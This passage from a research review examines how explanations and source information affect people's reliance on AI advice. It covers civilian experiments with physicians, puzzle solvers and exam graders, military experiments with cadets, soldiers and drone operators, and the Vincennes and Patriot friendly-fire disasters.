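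Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The meta-analysis describes an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

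The same researchers have since published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update limited to generative AI that covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

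In the new data, explanations are associated with larger gains over people working alone. This seems to reverse the 2024 finding, but the same gains would appear if explanations simply persuaded people to follow an accurate AI, as in the invented example with an AI that is right 95% of the time. The update reports no corresponding benefit over the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The result is also exploratory, because the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. Language-model agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

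### Explanations written by language models

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent success for explanations. Participants solved ten problems each, either LSAT logic questions or visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. "Recovery" means that a person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

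| Task and support | Agreement, AI right | Recovery, AI wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: with language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Puzzles: with language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
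| Puzzles: with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

The accuracy formula gives the final column. For the language model's LSAT explanations, the calculation is 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. These explanations meet the test for help, because people did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and their final accuracy was well above the AI's own 60%. But people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

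On the visual puzzles, no form of support did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. In a separate puzzle experiment, 27 people each answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed (3.66 to 3.61). Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

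Each group in the main comparison had only 20 people, so the LSAT result needs repeating. It also conflicts with the finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations gave no benefit on the LSAT. Their explanations were arguments of at most two sentences written by an expert, whereas the explanations that helped came from ChatGPT-5. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations, which did no better than before, so the difference is probably due to the explanations rather than the questions.

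*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could not check the answer themselves. High school graduates judged whether an AI had correctly solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that was too hard for most of them. Each person saw eight problems, four of which the AI had solved correctly. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the published results.

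| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |

An argument for the answer made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Of the explanations tested, only arguments on both sides clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group had 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a difference of 6 points could easily be chance.

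Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left those who saw only the answer close to guessing. The results better support a weaker claim, that one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept answers but also slightly more accurate. Even the most accurate group was right only about 60% of the time.

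### Doctors and cited sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested qualified users with a real system. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer of a language model that had searched textbooks and clinical guidelines, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer.

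Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The reported counts imply that the model itself was right about 87.5% of the time, and they allow the same split as in the invented example:

| | Physicians' accuracy, model right | Physicians' accuracy, model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model's answer | 73% | 52% | 70.8% |
| After | 90% | 34% | 82.6% |

The model helped the physicians a lot when it was right and hurt them a lot when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because the model was right so often. The physicians' relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so they did not simply defer to the model.

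Both rates depended heavily on whether a physician thought that at least one citation supported the model's answer:

| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's right answer after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage on the right disease can make a wrong answer look proven. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since physicians who were already losing confidence in the first answer may have read the passages more generously. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and no group saw answers without citations. The most alarming figure, 34.8%, comes from only 23 decisions. The study does show that when the model was wrong and physicians judged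 the evidence supportive, their own judgement of it did not protect them.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a large randomised experiment that compared formats for a language model's advice to radiologists over 2,020 assessments. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and helped radiologists rely on the advice more appropriately, while a differential diagnosis, which compares possible conditions, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. LMU Klinikum (2026), one of the participating hospitals, warned that short answers and bare lists can create misplaced confidence.

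Presenting alternatives thus seemed to help the high school graduates but harm the radiologists, possibly because the graduates read an explicit argument against the AI's answer. A list of conditions can look thorough without giving the reader a reason to doubt the first one.

Better explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study of chest images in which higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones, though expertise gave some protection. Overlays may have no effect. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an overlay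 raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

### When explanations help

These results make more sense if an explanation helps mainly by making an answer easier to check. Someone who has to solve the whole problem to find out whether the AI is right will often just agree with it. Raees and Papangelis describe this as a trade-off between the effort of thinking and its benefit, in which people rely on the AI less blindly when a mistake would matter to them.

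LSAT questions suit this account well because everything needed to answer them is on the page, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. An overlay shows which areas of an X-ray a model used, but a doctor still has to interpret the X-ray to judge whether the diagnosis is right.

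*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested the account more directly. Participants checked AI-generated answers, some with known errors, against a document. One group had the full document, another had passages retrieved from it by a search tool, and a third had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document, with comparable quality. People with the explanations were also fast, but they relied too much on the explanations and were less accurate. An explanation that gives a verdict lets readers skip the checking that a passage only shortens.

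Studies seem to conflict on whether showing sources reduces reliance on wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the dermatology study, sources that looked supportive were associated with more reliance on wrong answers. The results may differ because only some sources are enough to show whether an answer is right. If an AI says that a document gives a certain date, a reader can check the relevant line to see whether that is true. But an accurate textbook passage about a skin disease does not establish that a particular patient has it.

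People also need knowledge that the AI lacks. Examples include the bird experiment, the book reviews, and the analyst in Tomsett and colleagues' scenario who knows how the enemy paints its vehicles. But the clinicians who saw an overlay on a patient's bones had relevant knowledge and did not benefit from it. An explanation may have to connect that knowledge to the decision, with a statement such as "this answer depends on bone density, which is not a sign of pneumonia".

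Checking also takes time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer over them. If checking a label takes two minutes against the original report and 15 seconds against one quoted line, an analyst with ten minutes can check 5 labels the first way or 40 the second. An operator with ten seconds cannot do either, and can only use the explanation to decide at a glance whether to agree.

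### Remedies and their costs

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system. The first kind worked better in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Second opinions and "cognitive forcing" (designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept advice) had positive results. Highlighted features, similar past cases and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance.

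Findings on similar cases as explanations are mixed. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which similar cases were the only type of explanation that improved people's performance, and they did so on both tables of data and text. Findings on uncertainty are also mixed. *PaperTrail* cites two laboratory studies in which cues about uncertainty reduced over-reliance or helped people catch errors, while Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence figures improved people's trust in the AI but not their decisions.

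The simplest form of cognitive forcing is to make people decide before they see the advice. This gives them something to compare it with, but wrong advice can still sway them. The dermatology physicians all answered first, and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted. *AI Consilium* also reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

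Deciding before seeing the AI's label can take much longer. The review does not report how much time it adds, but a rough calculation gives the likely scale. If an analyst needs 40 seconds to judge an image unaided and 10 seconds to check the AI's label, deciding first takes 50 seconds instead of 10, and the number of labels the analyst can process in an hour falls from 360 to 72. Requiring it for only one label in ten would bring the average to 14 seconds and the hourly number to about 257. That would work only if the software could identify which labels needed the extra time, and selective displays of meta-information have the same difficulty.

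Slowing people down can also make them too sceptical. Palod and colleagues cite research by Bo and colleagues in which measures against over-reliance on language models reduced it but did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen when people reject more advice of every kind, including good advice.

Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of an alternative that would save time. Under their rule, the software accepts the AI's answer if its top two probabilities are far enough apart, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The rule would have raised accuracy on the puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%. The gain came entirely from accepting more of the AI's right answers (95.0% instead of 75.8%). When the AI was wrong, the final answer was right less often (31.2% instead of 37.5%). Nobody has yet tried the rule on a new group of people, and it would fail if the AI gave a wrong answer a much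 higher probability than any other.

### What carries over to military work

The percentages do not transfer to military operators, because an operator tracking a vehicle has different training, time pressure and AI reliability from a dermatologist. The risk that explanations will increase agreement with wrong outputs is more likely to transfer, since it appeared among crowd workers judging reviews and readers of chest images, with highlighted words as well as written rationales. Evaluators of a military display can test for it in the same way, by reporting people's accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs and comparing the human-AI team with the AI alone.

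Measuring how often operators catch an AI's mistakes requires enough mistakes to count. If a fusion system is right 95% of the time, a trial with 40 vehicles will contain about two, which is too few. Civilian researchers solve this by choosing cases on which the AI is often wrong. But participants who see an AI fail on four problems out of ten, especially if they get feedback, may become more suspicious than an operator who has seen a system be right all week. Operators might therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes than participants do in these experiments.

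The deliberately biased model in the clinicians' experiment is the closest civilian parallel to deception. Its mistakes followed a pattern, as would those of a model that mistook dummy launchers for real ones. An explanation meant to help operators catch such mistakes should give them something quick to check, such as the drone image next to one of a known dummy, rather than a fluent argument that the object is a launcher.

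Final accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, though they are seldom equally serious in a decision to strike. With the human accuracy figures from the invented example and 1,000 labels from a system that is right 95% of the time, people without explanations accept 25 wrong labels and reject 95 right ones. With explanations, they accept 42.5 wrong labels and reject 28.5 right ones, so total mistakes fall from 120 to 71. But if accepting a wrong label is ten times as serious as rejecting a right one, the weighted total rises from 345 to 453.5, and the explanations do more harm than good even though they raise accuracy by almost five points.

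## Experiments on AI advice in military tasks

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on how military people respond to wrong AI advice. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public who did the same task in 2022.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and then identified ten more, five easy and five hard. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, with part of the image obscured. After giving a first answer, they usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. For about one aircraft in eight, they instead saw a message that their team could not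 reach them, and their first answer stood.

The AI was imaginary. The researchers randomly varied whether each recommendation was right, whether it was attributed to an AI or a person, and whether the source was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". Kahn and colleagues call these high and low confidence, but the wording describes the source as a whole, so it is closer to a source reliability rating than to a score such as "80%" beside an individual label. The cadets saw no explanations of individual identifications, so the study cannot show whether explanations help. They also had little at stake, since they earned 0.1% of their course points for completing the survey, however well they did.

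The table shows how often participants changed their first answer.

| Advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| From a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From a source still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still being tested. No other difference within either group was statistically significant. The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain why. In both sets of figures, the cadets' rate is roughly 60% of the public's.

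To separate good switches from bad ones, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easy aircraft, where a careful person could check the AI's answer against a guide.

| Easy aircraft with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
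| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

The first row appears to be a share of all easy aircraft with AI advice, right or wrong, because 236 cadets × 5 aircraft × 44% is about 519. The second row covers only wrong advice, so it better shows how often the AI misled people. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI. The cadets' adjusted odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of the public's (95% interval 19% to 81%). The cadets probably made this mistake less often, but how much less is uncertain.

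The third row is harder to interpret. If half of the AI's advice was right, the cadets received right advice in about 258 of their 516 cases, and the study counts 229 of those, nearly nine in ten, as rejections. Yet the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so when the AI was right, they would usually have given the same answer before seeing its advice. The count therefore seems to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups. They acknowledge that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI, but if the count includes people who already agreed with the AI, it cannot be used to compare aversion between the groups.

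### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets' trust as better calibrated than the public's, partly because the cadets took more notice of how well the source had been tested. This was sensible given what they had been told, but the researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so a well-tested source was no more likely to be right than an untested one. The result therefore shows that cadets use meta-information about a source, but not that they give it the right weight.

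Random advice also favors cadets who keep their own answers. A cadet who is right 77% of the time and never switches will score 77%, while one who always follows advice that is right half the time will score 50%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the cadet who never switches would still score 77%, but the one who always follows the advice would score 95%. The reluctance to switch that protected cadets' scores in this experiment could hurt their scores with a good system.

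The two groups also differed in skill. The public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%. People who can do a task have better reason to keep their own answers. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

The time between the surveys is another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But the experiment also depends on how readily people believe an AI, and by May 2025 young adults had had more than two years to see chatbots give wrong answers in a confident tone. The public sample came from nine countries, though the researchers restricted it to people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Surveying a group of American students in 2025 would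 have made it easier to separate the effect of a military education from the effects of date and country.

Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 (44.6%) completed the survey. All 529 were taking a compulsory course, so the invitation reached cadets in every field of study. Participation was voluntary, however, and those who accepted may have been more conscientious than those who didn't.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their adjusted comparison, being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice but a person's AI background did not, which is some evidence against knowledge of AI as the cause. Selection for the academy, motivation or general training in making decisions could also explain this result.

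Cadets are also an imperfect stand-in for officers. They were about 23 years old on average and had not yet taken up their commissions. An officer who has used a system for months may know where it fails, or may have stopped checking because it is usually right. The experiment tested only whether cadets accepted wrong advice. It could not test what happens when an AI fails to flag an enemy aircraft, so the operator never looks at it. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the work with non-commissioned officers, other services and people later in their careers.

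### Soldiers using a language model

An experiment at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), used a real AI tool. The researchers gave 29 active-duty soldiers, mostly in their twenties, 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were irrelevant but contained the same keywords.

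The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions, citing a source for each answer, and 5 minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Fourteen of them used software based on a language model that answered questions with references, summarized the articles, and marked names, places and dates. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Their performance had no consequences for them apart from a raffle for vouchers.

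The researchers scored the answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The soldiers with AI scored over six and a half points more than those without it, and their probability estimates were closer to the analysts'. They did significantly better on four of the seven groups of questions, and those four had mainly short, factual answers. The AI made no significant difference on questions that called for an argument or a judgement between conflicting accounts.

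The AI search answered two trick questions incorrectly because it always finds a passage that might answer the question. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the correct answer was "none". An analyst who asked a similar tool which other sources had seen the missile launcher might get a report about a different vehicle, with a genuine reference attached.

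The soldiers also rated their confidence in their judgements, given the quality of the information, as low, medium or high. Those with AI were no more confident than those without, even though their estimates were closer to the experts'. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the time limit made both groups feel they had missed something. In the civilian puzzle experiment, by contrast, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy.

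This is evidence that such a tool can help soldiers who are short of time, but the groups were small, they worked on a single scenario, and a high score meant that answers agreed with experts, which doesn't prove they were correct. Because the experiment varied access to the whole tool, it cannot show whether the references, the summaries or the faster search produced the benefit.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), from a company that makes military simulators, deals with fighter pilots who direct uncrewed combat aircraft. It studies how the accuracy of recommendations affects trust, which is again a different question from whether an explanation helps.

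### Plans, reasons and uncertainty

The longest series of military experiments on explanation concerns people who control several uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent. Researchers in this field call a display "transparent" if it shows what the agent intends, why, and what it expects to happen. For a search for the missile launcher, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | What the operator sees |
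|---|---|
| Plan | "Send drone 2." |
| Plan and reasoning | "Send drone 2. It is the fastest and has a thermal camera." |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | "Send drone 2. It is the fastest and has a thermal camera. It should arrive in six minutes, but the wind forecast is uncertain." |

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the experiment that much of the later work builds on. Participants acted as operators, and for each mission a simulated agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because it had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted its first choice would therefore have scored 62.5%.

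Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display showed more information. They did not take longer or report a higher workload. The design favored explanations because participants had information that the agent lacked and could compare it with the agent's reasons. Operators often have no such information about a fused label.

Later experiments had less consistent results, especially on the effects of showing uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty to the display did not increase trust further, and that greater transparency need not increase workload. The trust result is not necessarily a failure, since stating uncertainty should sometimes make people more cautious. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles.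 Showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, but operators performed better and relied more on its key parts.

A 2024 experiment tested transparency and confidence separately. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission and could accept or reject automated advice. Greater transparency helped them use the advice more accurately. Showing the automation's confidence level had no overall effect on accuracy, although participants relied less on advice marked with lower confidence.

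Other results are less encouraging. In the first of two related experiments on human-agent teams, seeing the agent's reasoning made people less complacent, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again and worsened their performance. In the second, people knew more about their surroundings, and seeing the reasoning had little effect. In a US Army experiment on passing tasks back and forth between a person and automation, people understood the situation better with an opaque display than with a transparent one, and transparency alone did not significantly increase their trust.

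As in the civilian experiments, the benefit may depend on whether people can check or use what they see. An operator who knows the target is hidden under trees can use "It has a thermal camera" but has nothing to check when told "the forecast is uncertain". The findings on workload may not hold for an operator who is also listening to a radio and tracking 20 symbols.

### DARPA's user studies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US armed forces, ran the largest military-sponsored research programme on explanations. This four-year explainable AI programme began in 2017. According to DARPA's *explainable artificial intelligence*, it used two kinds of test problem, classification to represent intelligence analysis and machines learning to carry out simulated missions to represent autonomous systems. Gunning and Aha (2019) report in *DARPA’s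 Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the teams measured whether explanations improved users' understanding of the system, their trust in it and their performance at the task.

An explanation can affect understanding, trust and performance differently. For example, an explanation showing that a classifier relies on the ground around a vehicle should increase an analyst's understanding of the classifier and lower their trust in it, but it will improve performance only if the analyst can identify the vehicle some other way.

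About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that people needed help, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong. This last finding differs from the result of the experiment in which clinicians did not benefit from overlays that exposed a biased model. The programme covered many systems and tasks, so its general conclusions do not predict how a particular explanation will affect a particular group of users.

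One team got better results by changing how people used explanations. It adapted the after-action review, in which soldiers go through an exercise step by step and compare what happened with what they expected. Participants who examined an AI's decisions this way found more of the flaws in its reasoning and raised fewer false alarms than those who saw the explanations without the procedure. An operator with ten seconds has no time for a review, but a unit could hold one after each mission and use what it learns to decide when to distrust the system on the next one.

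### Pilots and explained target labels

An experiment with fighter pilots tested advice more like the fused label on an operator's map. The pilots classified objects using three displays. The first gave only text about the object, the second added an automatic suggestion of what it was, and the third also showed the sensor values behind the suggestion, beside uncertain values from past observations. The pilots took longer to decide with the second and third displays than with text alone. With the third, they classified the most objects correctly and gave the highest trust ratings.

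This result supports showing operators the evidence behind a label, and it comes from pilots trained for the job. However, the benefit came with extra seconds, which may matter more in combat than a small gain in accuracy. The experiment measured the pilots' initial trust, so it does not show how they would use the display after months of flying with it.

Another pair of experiments used air combat scenarios developed with Royal Air Force aircrew. In one, participants with low trust in the system made fewer correct decisions about which of three hostile aircraft posed the greatest threat. In the other, participants had to judge whether the system's explanations for a single aircraft were correct. Few studies test this, although an explanation gives little protection to an operator who cannot recognise when it is wrong.

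### The E-AID demonstrator

Europe's best-known attempt to let military users try explanations of target labels is the Ethical AI Demonstrator (E-AID), part of the Future Combat Air System, a planned European network of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021) announced in August that Airbus had commissioned the German research institute and a software company to build E-AID with help from former fighter pilots, with first results due by the end of the year. In October, FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021) described a task in which an uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force to look for SA-22 air-defence vehicles, and the user has to assess as many potential targets as possible in a limited time.

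*Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) describes the fullest design. Users would search for targets with and without AI so that the two could be compared. Before confirming a target, they could enlarge the image and see which parts the AI had recognised. They could also see which sensor had "tipped the scales" towards a hostile classification and how confident the system was in each kind of sensor, and check whether the target met the rules of engagement. The design is unusually relevant because it would combine explanation and meta-information for a fused output. Koch also wanted to prevent soldiers from confirming recommendations simply because they trusted the system.

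*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler version, which plays a synthetic video of military vehicles among civilian buildings from an Airbus pilot-training simulator. A real Airbus target-recognition system detects and classifies the vehicles. The user can confirm a detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation. A heatmap beside the video shows which parts of the image influenced the classification.

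The heatmaps come from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). Like the covering method described earlier, LIME hides parts of an image and records how the score changes, but it hides many combinations of parts and fits a simple formula to estimate how much each part contributed. The team needed a method that works on a black box because Airbus supplied the recogniser as one. The formula is approximate, so the heatmaps need the same faithfulness tests as other overlays.

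The E-AID demonstrator has almost everything an experiment requires, because the software collects users' reactions and its designers, having scripted the scene, know what each vehicle really is. But Osswald and colleagues present it as a basis for discussing ethics. They report no measurements of accuracy, reliance or decision time, and no later results are known. E-AID is therefore evidence that engineers can show explanations to an operator, but not that the explanations improve the operator's decisions.

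### The missing experiment

The studies that come nearest to testing an explained, fused output each lack something different.

| Study | People | AI | What varied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and civilians | Imaginary | Source of advice and how well tested it was | Measured |
| Nitzl and colleagues | Serving soldiers | Real, but text only | Access to the whole tool | Measured against experts |
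| Mercado and colleagues | People playing operators | Simulated agent | Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | Measured |
| Osswald and colleagues | Users of a demonstration | Real, on synthetic video | Nothing; a heatmap is part of the display | Not reported |

None of the four experiments tested trained operators on a working system that fuses data from several kinds of sensor, with and without explanations, and measured their decisions separately for right and wrong labels. The fighter pilots' experiment shows that part of such a test is possible. It does not show whether explanations would help people who already know a system well, or when the system's mistakes come from a decoy, an old report or one source repeating another.

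Researchers could run such an experiment with recorded data from an exercise, where they know what every vehicle was. One group of operators would see only the label, a second would also see which source contributed most, and a third would see all of this plus the age and reliability of each source. The recordings would have to include enough wrong labels to analyze, some caused by decoys and repeated reports.

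The experiment need not be large. If 20 operators in each group each saw 10 wrong labels, each group would make 200 decisions about them. If explanations cut the acceptance of wrong labels from 18% to 8%, roughly the gap between the public and the cadets at West Point, the experiment would measure that difference to within about 7 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because each operator's decisions tend to be similar. Sixty operators in total would be a lot to ask of a busy air force, but that is about a quarter of the number of cadets who took part at West Point.

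## Systems in use, their rules and their failures

Armed forces have used fused displays in combat for decades, with the trained operators and real enemies that the experiments lacked. Outsiders know about those displays mostly from official demonstrations, journalism and inquiries into disasters. For two disasters, official reports compare what the equipment recorded or displayed with what the crew believed.

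### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its officers mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

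The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's computers had recorded the engagement on tape, so the investigators could compare the data with the crew's reports.

| | What the tapes recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A continuous climb, to about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | A descent towards the ship |
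| Transponder | A Mode III code, which civil and military aircraft both use | A Mode II code, which only military aircraft use |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 |

The case is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no correct identification from Aegis to reject. The recorded data fitted an airliner, and Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but it had not labelled the track "airliner". Fighters and airliners shared the airport at Bandar Abbas, and the crew routinely treated any aircraft leaving it as "unknown, assumed enemy" until somebody identified it. Crew members then misread or overlooked correct data and identified this one as an F-14.

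The military transponder code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had pointed his equipment at the airport and did not adjust its range setting as the airliner flew on, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could appear to belong to Flight 655. This was a failure of the matching step, and a note of the distance to the reply's source might have exposed it.

The reported descent is harder to explain. The investigators attributed it to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack. *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001) describes another possible cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number was then assigned to an American aircraft descending far away. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude.

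The display did not make the climb obvious either. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout, and the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to read the number twice and compare the readings. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The official review recommended studying ways to show the altitude trend on the large screens, which would require only an arrow beside the aircraft's symbol.

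### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they killed the two crew members of a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, and on 2 April they killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Both times the Patriot software had misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They interrogated the target's transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

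The symbol did not show how weak the evidence behind it was. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The lack of a transponder reply was also weak evidence of a threat, because the Tornado's transponder had probably failed and the battery had no codes loaded for one of the modes it could have used. The battery's crew had little access to the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they depended on a radio link through another battery.

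The Patriot crew's training made it harder to question the symbol. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. It also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A display showing that the classification was only seconds old might therefore have helped, although people who believe a missile is heading for them have a strong reason not to wait.

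The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in 2005. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, that its means of identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that the links between sensors were inadequate. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles.

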